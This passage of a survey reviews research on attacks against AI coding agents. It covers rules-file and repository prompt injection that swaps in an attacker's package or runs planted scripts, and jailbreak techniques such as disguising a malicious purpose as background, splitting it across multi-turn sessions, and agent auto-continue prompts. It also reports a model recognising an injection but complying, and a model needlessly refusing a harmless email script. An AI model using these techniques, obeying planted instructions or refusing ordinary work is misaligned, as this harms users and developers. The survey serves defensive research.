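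The planted text is meant to make the agent replace a well-known software package with one that the attacker has published. The danger is similar to that of invented package names, except that here the attacker chooses the name in advance. The resulting program may work correctly while also running the attacker's code. This counts as insecure output because the harmful package becomes part of what the developer builds, even if the developer's own code has no flaw for a static analyser to find.

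Wang and colleagues built ten substitute packages that worked like the originals but printed a harmless message, and kept them on a private copy of the Python package registry. They then used a language model to search for effective wording by analysing why earlier attempts had failed and rewriting them. The tests covered eight agent frameworks and 13 models, all with human confirmation switched off.

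For each agent they first identified the tasks in which it imported the genuine package without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of those tasks in which the finished code imported the attacker's package instead. In the OpenHands framework with five open models, it averaged 79%. The average was 68% when the program also had to run and trigger the message. Here the attacker had practised on the same agent, but wording developed on one agent also worked on others:

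| Agent and model | Lowest rate among five packages | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 59% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 39% | 98% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75% | 94% |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 69% | 98% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 81% | 96% |

More capable models were generally easier to mislead. When the attack used wording developed on another model, the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the attacker's package in 23% to 50% of tasks, depending on the package, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at least 95%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow rules files more faithfully. This fits the earlier finding that insecure comments misled GPT-4 more easily than CodeLlama. But capability isn't the only factor, since GPT-5.5's rate was 39% for the numerical package NumPy.

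Most of the tasks asked for a short standalone program. When the agents had to edit several files in a real project, the rate fell to 18.6%, about 8 of 43 tasks, so the headline rate doesn't carry over to everyday work on large projects. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger amount of code in the prompt, which makes the planted text a smaller share of the model's input.

The attack also didn't depend entirely on the new search method. In Wang and colleagues' results, an older automated search called TAP has an average success rate of about 45% across the same 25 combinations. They nevertheless describe existing methods as largely ineffective, and compare their own result with a hand-written injection that succeeded 15% of the time.

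Claude Code looks the most resistant, but partly because the attacker's package wasn't installed. Its finished code imported the package in 27 of the 87 tasks involving NumPy. In another 33 of them, it tried to import the package, found that it wasn't installed and went back to NumPy. It therefore initially followed the planted instruction in 60 tasks, and in more than half of those only the failed import prevented the attack. It recognised the instruction as suspicious and refused in 16 tasks. In three others, it identified the text as an attack but still complied.

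### Poisoned repositories and issue reports

An attacker who controls a repository can plant files that do harm when an agent runs them. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how the honest user's request affects this risk. The researchers modified 20 real repositories in four languages and gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of work. They also varied the phrasing of the request and the extra rules supplied to the agent, across 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if a planted script sent a secret to the researchers' test server, so the study measures whether the agent was hijacked, not whether it wrote vulnerable code.

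The attack's success depended most on the task the user gave the agent. It succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, compared with 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Running tests was also the riskiest request in smaller experiments with GPT-5.5, OpenCode and Claude Code. A person who ran the poisoned tests without reading them would have been attacked too, so this is not entirely a failure of the agent.

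Phrasing had a smaller effect. Very short, indirect requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 49%). Typos and vague wording seemed to make attacks slightly more likely to succeed, but the difference could be due to chance.

Even the result for short requests is less certain than its interval implies. Zhu and colleagues first tried 15 styles on part of the benchmark and kept the three whose attack results differed most from the baseline, which favours styles whose differences were large by chance. They also give two conflicting explanations. One is that a short request makes the agent stop before it reaches the planted script, which would mean only that the agent did less of the work. The other is that a short request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the script.

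Attackers can also plant instructions in issue reports, because anyone can file one with a public project. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which text in an issue's title led an agent to run shell commands. This happened in a copy of the workflow that sorted incoming issues for Cline, a coding agent. The paper also lists IssueTrojanBench, which tests three coding agents with malicious issues in two Python repositories.

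Even a request to look for vulnerabilities can expose the user to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The institute showed that planted text could make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's program while they reviewed a repository, although the user had asked only for a security check.

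### What developers report about injection

In September 2025, OpenAI reported in a system card, a report on safety and capabilities, that GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of prompt injections in a coding test. Some of the injections were meant to make the model abandon its task or give a meaningless final answer. These outcomes are easy to count, but they provide little evidence about how the model would handle a determined attacker or whether an injection could make it write vulnerable code.

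In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives less reassuring results from a harder test. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade practised on 40 coding scenarios with earlier models, then made 200 attempts in each of the same scenarios against the newer models.

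For models with extended thinking, the table gives the share of all attack attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Attempts | Scenarios | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
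| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The attack success rate was 0.56%, but with 200 attempts the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in a third of the scenarios. The more relevant figure depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets, and a later section gives the formula for repeated attempts. Planted text can reach thousands of agents at once, which gives an attacker many attempts, but each failed attempt risks discovery.

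Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't usually know the exact scenario or get 200 tries at it. But the test was lenient towards the new models in one respect, because the attacker had practised on their predecessors. Someone who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports the newer results, from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people had devised in public competitions. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, other tools and control of a graphical interface. The probability that an attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, or 0.3% within 15 attempts in coding scenarios alone. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, 9.2% across all the scenarios it was tested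 on, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

In about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, a safety filter passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. This made no visible difference across the whole benchmark, where the attack success rate was 0.06% for runs that Opus 4.8 took over and 0.07% for the rest. However, Opus 4.8 had done worst in July's coding test, which used an automated, persistent attacker, so its low rate on a fixed set of attacks may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic says, though, that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in all its injection tests, including the adaptive ones.

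Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and Tessa and colleagues make much the same complaint about benign prompts. For Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the September test also let the safety filter pass requests to an older model. Still, the choice of attacks clearly affects an adversarial score, just as the choice of tasks affects a benign one.

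These rates measure how often a model followed injected instructions. The Gray Swan scenarios involve stolen data, deleted files, compromised systems and unwanted payments. A model could do very well on them and still copy an insecure convention from a poisoned project, because a misleading variable name doesn't look like a command.

### Defences

A reminder to write secure code gives limited protection against INSEC. When Jenko and colleagues added one to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's prompts, the share of vulnerable code fell from 76% to 62%, compared with 22% without an attack. The attacker hadn't prepared for the reminder and could have repeated the search with the reminder in place, so the benefit may be smaller.

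They also tried to remove or detect the planted comment:

- Deleting all comments from the prompt would delete the attacker's too, but it reduced function to 89.6% of its normal level even without an attack. Models use comments to work out what the code should do.
- Banning unusual characters didn't help. Restricted to plain characters, the search still raised the vulnerable share from 17.1% to 73.1%.
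- A filter can reject prompts that a language model rates as highly improbable. Tuned for the best overall detection, it caught at least 89% of attacked prompts but rejected so many harmless ones that function fell below 30% of normal. Tuned to reject no harmless prompts, it caught no attacks.

The researchers suggest that a provider could also look for a string that recurs unusually often, since INSEC sends the same comment with every request. They did not test this.

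Rules files are a difficult case for detectors because a legitimate one also consists of instructions to the agent. Wang and colleagues ran five injection detectors on 100 harmless rules files and 100 copies with planted text:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
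| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

PIShield has the best balance between false alarms and missed attacks, but it would still be hard to use. If one rules file in 1,000 were malicious, PIShield would flag about 110 harmless files and have a one-in-five chance of missing the malicious one. The registry check that worked well against invented packages wouldn't help, because the attacker has published this package. A list of approved packages should stop this attack, though someone would have to maintain it, and Wang and colleagues did not try one.

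Other defences limit what an agent can do after an injection has succeeded. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* tested nine such settings on six coding agents, all running the model GLM-5.2, in 2,500 trials. The share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect rose from 29.2% to 95.6% when the agents could act without asking for approval. Cutting off network access reduced this share from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 24.5 percentage points. The starting rates differ because the tasks and agents differed between settings.

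In the poisoned repositories, security rules made Codex warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run. Security instructions can be more effective against openly harmful requests. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lowered the share of harmful commands that agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%, but the paper makes no claim about instructions planted in a project.

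Network limits and approval prompts are sensible protection against hijacking, but they do little to prevent vulnerable code. An agent can write an injectable database query without network access, and the developer has already approved edits to the file. Blocking the network would stop the agent from installing an attacker's package, but the line that imports it could remain in the program for the next person who runs it.

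A developer who checks the finished code doesn't need to spot the injection. But this check is harder in practice than in the INSEC experiment, where CodeQL was accurate partly because the researchers knew which weakness to look for in each task. The developer wouldn't know, and Jenko and colleagues point out that an attacker could aim for weaknesses that static analysers tend to miss.

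## Jailbreaks that make models write malicious code

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants harmful code such as spyware. Working spyware with no vulnerabilities is about the worst thing the model could write, yet a static analyser might well pass it, because a program can record someone's keystrokes without containing an injectable query. Careful coding doesn't prevent this harm, so the main safeguard is refusal, which researchers test by counting how often a model declines.

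In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) review 13 public collections of malicious coding requests and criticize the literature for routinely confusing tests of refusal with tests for vulnerable code. A benign prompt gives the model nothing to refuse, so a test on benign prompts can't measure refusal. For the same reason, a successful jailbreak doesn't show that such a test overstated the security of the code that honest users get.

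One of the 13 collections, Scam2Prompt, doesn't fit this division. Its 1,559 prompts are innocent requests from developers that led models to write code containing the address of a scam website. In a wider test that added seven models from 2025, the rate of such code ranged from 12.7% to 43.8%. These rates don't carry over to everyday requests, because the collection contains only prompts that had already produced such code in all four models used to build it. Refusing malicious requests wouldn't help, since the prompts are benign, and a search for common weaknesses would probably miss the scam addresses.

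### Models that pass one test and fail the other

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, tested whether the same models would assist cyberattacks and whether they would write insecure code. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for help with 1,000 cyberattack tasks, 99.7% of its responses were safe. On CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL to look for flaws, only 64.1% of Claude's programs were secure. The open model Qwen3-32B gave safe responses slightly less often (98.3%) but wrote secure programs clearly more often (78.1%).

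Training a model to write more secure code can make it respond less safely to malicious requests. ProSec, a hardening method, raised the secure-and-functional rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48% to 56% on CWEval's Python tasks. On the cyberattack requests, the same training lowered the model's share of safe responses from 99.1% to 82.5%. Perhaps training a model to answer every coding prompt with code makes it less likely to refuse, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

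The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university competition that ended in 2025, counted both vulnerable code and help with an attack as unsafe. Five teams built coding models, and five red teams tried to elicit unsafe responses from them over three tournaments. In each tournament, a red team could probe a model in 200 conversations of up to five turns and then submit up to 200 new conversations.

Liu and colleagues, whose team won on the defending side, replayed 1,000 conversations from the final on other models. Claude Sonnet 4 gave malicious help in 8.2% of them and vulnerable code in 42.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini gave malicious help in 3.6% and vulnerable code in 46.4%. Attackers seem to get vulnerable code far more easily than malicious code. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the results don't show how many conversations were meant to elicit each failure, and a static analyser judged one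 failure while a language model judged the other. The red teams had also tuned their attacks to a different model, a small version of PurpCode.

### Why plainly worded requests flatter a model

Many refusal tests state the malicious purpose openly. AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests from 2023, includes 36 about code. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny open model, refused all 36, so it would look perfectly safe on this test. But it refused 8.3% of the better disguised requests written for *MoCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). AdvBench is also easy to download, so developers may have trained their models on it.

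In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Qin and colleagues (2025) disguised malicious requests with an attack called CodeJailbreaker. The instruction asks for routine software maintenance, and the malicious purpose appears elsewhere in the prompt as background information. Across seven models and 182 requests from an earlier benchmark, RMCBench, the average attack success rate was 49.4% with the benchmark's plain wording and 79.1% with the disguise. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse.

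The disguised prompts still stated their purpose. Ouyang and colleagues argue that safety training mostly uses examples in which the instruction itself is harmful, so models learn to check the instruction and not the rest of the prompt. CodeLlama-13B was an exception and refused slightly more often when the request was disguised. A well-known jailbreak template was even less reliable, raising Gemini 2.0's attack success rate from 73% to 97% but lowering GPT-4's from 36% to 23%. Testing one type of disguise is therefore not enough to find a model's worst case.

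Sometimes an attacker only has to avoid certain words. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave RMCBench's requests to coding agents. Some requests name the type of attack, while others describe what the program should do without naming it. The agents produced harmful code much more often for the second group. The percentages imply group sizes of 80 and 102, so the requests aren't matched pairs, and some of the difference may come from the tasks.

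| Study | Model, and agent where there is one | Plain request | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 36.3% | 80.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.3% | 82.4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | 50.0% | 45.1% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPT-4.1 in OpenHands | 15.0% | 49.0% |
| Saha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 in OpenHands | 63.8% | 92.2% |
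| Saha and colleagues | GPT-5.1-Codex-mini in Codex | 16.3% | 37.3% |

The rates can be compared only within a study, because Ouyang and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, while Saha and colleagues counted only results that a judge rated as harmful.

Existing code can hide malicious intent too. Saha and colleagues also gave agents malicious programs with a piece missing and asked them to fill the gap. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 32% of requests in an empty folder, 88% when the folder held one unfinished malicious file and 91% when it held a whole project. The agent probably treats these requests as ordinary code completion. But these successes help an attacker less than those in an empty folder, because the attacker has to supply the rest of the program.

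Wahed and colleagues' benchmark covers 13 types of malicious software. Its multi-turn prompts spread a task over a conversation, in up to five steps that look harmless on their own. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower on these than on single-turn jailbreaks, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's was 54 points lower. Across all test prompts, the commercial models' refusal rates ranged from 13.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 54.5% for Amazon Nova Pro.

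It isn't obvious that a model should refuse every such step. One of Wahed and colleagues' conversations begins with a request for a program that lists, moves and copies documents, which any file manager does. A model that refused this would be of little use, and one that helps cannot know what the user will ask next. It is fair to count a failure only when the model keeps helping after the conversation as a whole has become suspicious. Wahed and colleagues wrote all the turns in advance, so a real attacker who could react to each answer might do better.

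### Newer coding agents

These models are now old, and their refusal rates for plain requests are out of date. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) in GitHub Copilot between April and June 2026. They used 204 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. When asked directly, the four models complied in 8 of 816 cases (1%). Two simple single-step disguises did not raise this rate.

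Kumar and Maple then spread the same requests over a longer programming session in which most steps looked like normal development. All 816 attempts succeeded. The first harmful answer came after about six exchanges, and the models wrote the harmful content into project files instead of the chat. The user supplied the benchmark's questions but no part of any answer.

The rise from 1% to 100% is the largest gap between plain and disguised requests in any of these studies, but only 78 of the 204 requests concern software. Those 78 come from *Code Red!* (2025), a benchmark of harmful programming tasks. The other 126 cover harmful behavior in general and account for 504 of the 816 successes. On the software requests alone, the models complied 8 of 312 times (2.6%) when asked directly and all 312 times in the longer session.

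The 816 successes aren't independent either. Kumar and Maple started a fresh session for each model and condition, then usually added requests in small batches. Once a model has complied within a session, it will tend to keep complying, so the evidence may amount to a handful of successful sessions. This still counts against the four models, because an attacker needs only one such session. But it gives little indication of how often a different attacker would succeed, or how OpenAI's models would have done.

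The software around a model also affects how firmly it refuses. *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test in 2025 but did worse in Claude Code. In an ablation by Saha and colleagues, putting a model inside an agent multiplied the attack success rate for openly malicious requests by 1.6 on average. They found that models that refused at first complied later, after the agent software automatically told them to continue. Part of the increase therefore comes from that automatic message, though a persistent user could send the same one. GPT-4.1's attack success rate instead fell from 34% alone to 15% in the agent, partly because the model stopped to ask questions that nobody answered.

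### Whether the malicious code works

Most of these studies never ran the code. Wahed and colleagues used keyword matching and a language model to judge the text of each answer, and they counted even partial help or an explanation as a failure. Ouyang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, although it was also one of the seven models they tested.

An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, 97 answers from CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder contained an agreement to help followed by an empty function. They therefore added a stricter measure, the share of requests for which the code matched the malicious purpose. That share averaged 42.6% with plain requests and 64.8% with disguised ones. The researchers checked 91 of the judge's verdicts on this measure by hand and agreed with 94.5% of them.

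Kumar and Maple had two human experts judge whether each of 816 answers was specific and usable, and both experts passed all of them. This standard is more demanding than checking only that the model didn't refuse, but since no answer failed, the experts' agreement can't show that they would have rejected a weak one.

Saha and colleagues ran the code in sealed containers with restricted network access. On average, 58% of requests in an empty folder led to code that the judge called harmful, and 27% led to harmful code that ran to the end without an error. In the multi-file projects, the figures were 74% and 31%. With a single unfinished file, they were 71% and 4%. The second figure was so low largely because the agents had trouble editing the file correctly. Judging only the text would have made the single-file attacks look about as dangerous as the multi-file ones.

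Malware that runs without errors may still fail to do the intended damage. *RedCode* (2024) checked generated malware with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and they flagged relatively little of it as malicious. The paper takes this as a sign that the generated malware was much less harmful than malware written by people. However, antivirus programs can also miss new code because they haven't seen it before, so the result is hard to interpret.

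Young and Moody found that none of the 13 collections came with a standard statistic for how well judges agree on what counts as a refusal. The collections also differ in their requests and in how they define success, so a 40% refusal rate on one can't be compared with a 60% rate on another.

### PurpCode: training against both failures

Liu and colleagues built PurpCode to write fewer vulnerabilities and to refuse malicious requests. They trained it in three steps:

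1. They collected nearly 92,000 pieces of suspect code and kept the 7,288 in which CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, confirmed a flaw. A language model wrote prompts likely to produce similar code. Together with malicious requests from public datasets, this gave 93,000 prompts, and automated jailbreak methods added about 33,500 disguised versions.
2. In rule learning, a model sees the security rules that apply to a prompt and writes a safety analysis before its answer. For a request to load a YAML file, the analysis should mention the safe loader, which Kimi-K3 failed to use when it rebuilt the archive service. The researchers keep answers that pass their checks and train the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.
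3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer normally earns 1 point if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any.

In the last step, the model learned that an answer without code always counts as secure, much as SVEN earned credit for a function that contained only comments. Liu and colleagues therefore gave full marks on secure-coding prompts only to answers that included code. They still gave refusals 0.8 points because some requests deserve a refusal.

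A refusal reward of 0.8 points still encourages caution. If the model has a probability p of writing secure code for a prompt, an attempt earns p points on average, so on such prompts alone, refusing earns more whenever p is below 0.8. To counteract this, the training mix includes 46,000 ordinary coding exercises and 11,000 basic security questions, where a needless refusal earns nothing.

The full 32-billion-parameter model did well against most jailbreaks. It withstood 95.7% of attempts by one automated search method, compared with 14.1% for Qwen3-32B. It withstood 87.8% of attempts by a multi-turn attack, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest it did worse than Sonnet 4 there because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn prompts. PurpCode gave malicious help in 1.8% of the 1,000 competition conversations and vulnerable code in 22.4%, about half Sonnet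 4's rate for vulnerable code.

They also compared training methods on one base model, the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters:

| | Base model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Secure and functional (CWEval, Python) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Safe responses to cyberattack requests | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 96.2% |
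| Legitimate security requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |

PurpCode's security rate rose by 59 points, but its secure-and-functional rate on CWEval rose by 4. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the benchmark has 25 tasks and the gain is a single task. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and PurpCode's general coding ability did not decline, since its score on a stricter version of HumanEval rose slightly. Still, the older hardening methods also showed a large gain on a security test scored by an analyser and little change on a test of both security and functionality.

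Another weakness of the competition result is that CodeGuru both helped train PurpCode and checked its code for vulnerabilities. PromSec has the same problem, because Bandit both guided and scored it. CodeLMSec is a fairer test because it uses CodeQL.

SafeCoder's low score in the last row probably reflects some nonsense answers as well as refusals, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as extreme caution. Their judge also marks down irrelevant answers, and SafeCoder's training had badly damaged this model's programming ability.

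### Refusing legitimate security work

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find. A tester and a criminal may need the same program, but the tester has permission from the target's owner. A model can't verify that permission from the prompt, because a criminal can falsely claim to be a tester. Similarly, the safety of the user-supplied backup script that CodeQL passed depended on who could supply it.

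Developers therefore have to choose between a stricter model that blocks some honest users and a more lenient one that helps some criminals. CyberSecEval, a family of security tests from Meta, uses 750 legitimate requests that resemble malicious ones to measure how often a model blocks honest users. The 32-billion-parameter PurpCode failed to give an appropriate answer to 7.3% of these requests, compared with 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22.5% for Qwen3-32B. The smaller PurpCode refused less than its base model, so stricter training doesn't have to block more honest users. The larger one, though, refused far too often after rule learning alone.

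The PurpCode paper gives an example where refusal can be the wrong response to a careless prompt. The user asks for a short Python program to send an email, with the instruction not to consider security measures. The model declines, on the ground that it can't write code that deliberately leaves them out. Sending an email is harmless, and the user may only have wanted a simple example. A secure version with a sentence of explanation would have served them better.

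Anthropic's recent models show the same tension. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. *Claude Code*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results, gives numbers for two other configurations. Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of malicious tasks and succeeded at 92.8% of legitimate and dual-use ones, while Sonnet 4.6 with an extra safety reminder refused 80.9% and succeeded at 97.5%. In Kumar and Maple's plain chat, Sonnet 4.6 refused all but one of 204 requests, so even refusal rates for direct requests depend heavily on the test.

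Which configuration is better depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose 1,000 tasks like those in Anthropic's test include 10 malicious ones. Mythos Preview would refuse between one and two more of the 10 than Sonnet 4.6 and fail at about 47 more of the other 990. That is roughly 30 more failed legitimate tasks for each extra malicious one refused. Some of those failures may be unrelated to refusal, and comparing two different models doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one model stricter. But when malicious requests are rare, even a small rate of wrongful refusal affects many more legitimate users than attackers. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one successful attacker can do.

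Anthropic has tried to make false alarms less disruptive. When Claude Fable 5's safety filter flags a request, the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of being refused outright. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch, but it calls the cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: The System Card*, a review of the next release, reports that Anthropic widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity filter as the model became more capable, but that false alarms had become less of a problem than at Fable 5's launch.

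Better detection would ease the trade-off, but each approach has an unresolved problem. Kumar and Maple recommend inspecting the files an agent writes and monitoring whole sessions, but they say nobody yet knows how to do this without obstructing legitimate security research. Saha and colleagues told agents to assess both the request and the existing code before starting. This cut compliance with the malicious multi-file projects by 19 to 43 points for four of five models and barely changed it for the fifth. They tested it only on malicious projects, so they don't know how many legitimate ones it would block. Wahed and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate from 49.0% to 79.8% by training it on their prompts, with almost no loss on general programming exercises. However, those exercises include little security work, where wrongful refusals would be most likely.

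Refusal also protects the public only if attackers can't get equally good code elsewhere. Saha and colleagues generated the malicious projects for their multi-file test using a freely available version of a Mistral model with its safeguards removed. Of the 182 projects it wrote, 180 passed their checks for working as the intended type of malware.

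## What a worst-case criterion for code generation would measure

Most of the figures so far, for vulnerable code and refusals alike, are averages over prompts that researchers chose, so success on one prompt makes up for failure on another. Tessa and colleagues reject this offsetting when they call security a worst-case property, but they don't define a score to replace the average. Defining one for a stated set of prompts is easier than deciding which prompts belong in the set and how thoroughly someone has to search for the worst one.

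### From an average to a worst-case score

Take a benchmark with T tasks, each written in m variants, such as the mailing-list request with different wording or different comments. Let x(t, v) be 1 if the model's output for variant v of task t is both secure and functional, and 0 if it isn't. Then

average secure-and-functional rate = (sum of x(t, v) over all tasks and variants) / (T × m)

worst-case score = (sum over all tasks of the smallest x(t, v) among the task's variants) / T

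One failure makes the smallest value 0, so a task counts only if the model succeeds on every variant.

The average and worst-case scores can differ widely. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the tasks with each of ten variants. If the same tasks fail every time, the worst-case score is also 90%. If failures are independent, it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each variant causes failures on a different tenth of the tasks, it is 0%. The average is 90% in all three cases, but an attacker who can choose the variant for each task could cause failures on 10%, about 65% or 100% of the tasks, respectively.

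*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a score of this kind, Robust Pass, for whether code works. For each type of change to a prompt, such as typos or synonyms, the researchers made five random versions and gave credit only if the model's programs passed the unit tests for all five. Their main results combine related types of change, so a model had to succeed on 50 versions of each task description. The largest model they tested, CodeGen with 16 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of HumanEval's problems from the original descriptions and 12.8% when it had to succeed on all 50 versions. They also gave models half-finished programs and rewrote the existing code without changing what it did. On another set of exercises, this cut CodeGen's score from 57.1% to 3.8%.

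*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extended the test to Java, C++ and JavaScript, with stricter unit tests. All six models did worse on altered prompts, and the size of the drop depended on the programming language. In the earlier study, larger models scored higher on Robust Pass, but here some larger models were more fragile than smaller ones. Both studies altered prompts at random, so they measure robustness to accidental changes. An attacker who searched for damaging changes would probably find worse ones.

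A worst-case score is also more sensitive than an average to mistakes in the test. When Wang, Li and colleagues checked their altered prompts, most annotators agreed that the meaning was intact for 90% of them. If the other 10% were spread randomly across tasks, about 41% of tasks with five variants would include at least one whose meaning had changed, and a model could lose credit for following that prompt correctly. Likewise, a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of good programs at random would take 2 points off a perfect model's average but 18 points off its worst-case score over ten variants.

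Chance has a similar effect. A model that succeeds 98% of the time on one unaltered prompt will succeed ten times in a row only 82% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues avoided this by making the models always pick the most likely next token. A test that samples outputs should also run the unaltered prompt as many times as there are variants, because only a drop below the success rate for those repeated runs can be due to the changes.

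### How many attempts the attacker gets

Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, an attacker may simply try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

Secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs is good, meaning both secure and functional. It suits a developer who can test several programs and keep a good one. An attacker needs only one bad program, so a worst-case test should measure the chance that all k are good. If s of n sampled programs are good, that chance is C(s, k) / C(n, k). If half of a model's programs are good, ten attempts include at least one good program about 99.9% of the time, but all ten are good only about 0.1%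 of the time.

Published success rates for repeated attacks usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, report results from two injection tests. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST repeated attacks that tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. VentureBeat reports attacks on an agent that controls a graphical interface. All these tests measure hijacking, not whether generated code is vulnerable.

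| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% | NIST |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

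The formula fails here because some targets are harder than others. An attack that always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest has a success rate of 1%, however often the attacker repeats it in each scenario. The figures for Opus 4.5 fit a milder version of this. The formula's prediction is nearly right for ten attempts but much too high for 100, when mostly hard targets remain. For Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding test, a success rate of 0.56% per attempt gives a prediction of 67% after 200 attempts, twice the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

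Attackers benefit when some attacks work better than others. If someone has 100 different attacks on one target, and one always works while the rest never do, the average is again 1%, but trying them all is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from failures can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, while a provider who blocks users after a few suspicious prompts can keep the rate below it. Researchers therefore have to measure the risk after many attempts, because they can't calculate it from the average for one.

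NIST also recommends reporting each harmful task separately. Its 57% average combined sending a harmless email with running a malicious program, which was highly dangerous and often succeeded. An average over weaknesses in code can hide similar differences, because a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a server is usually worse than a weak password rule.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

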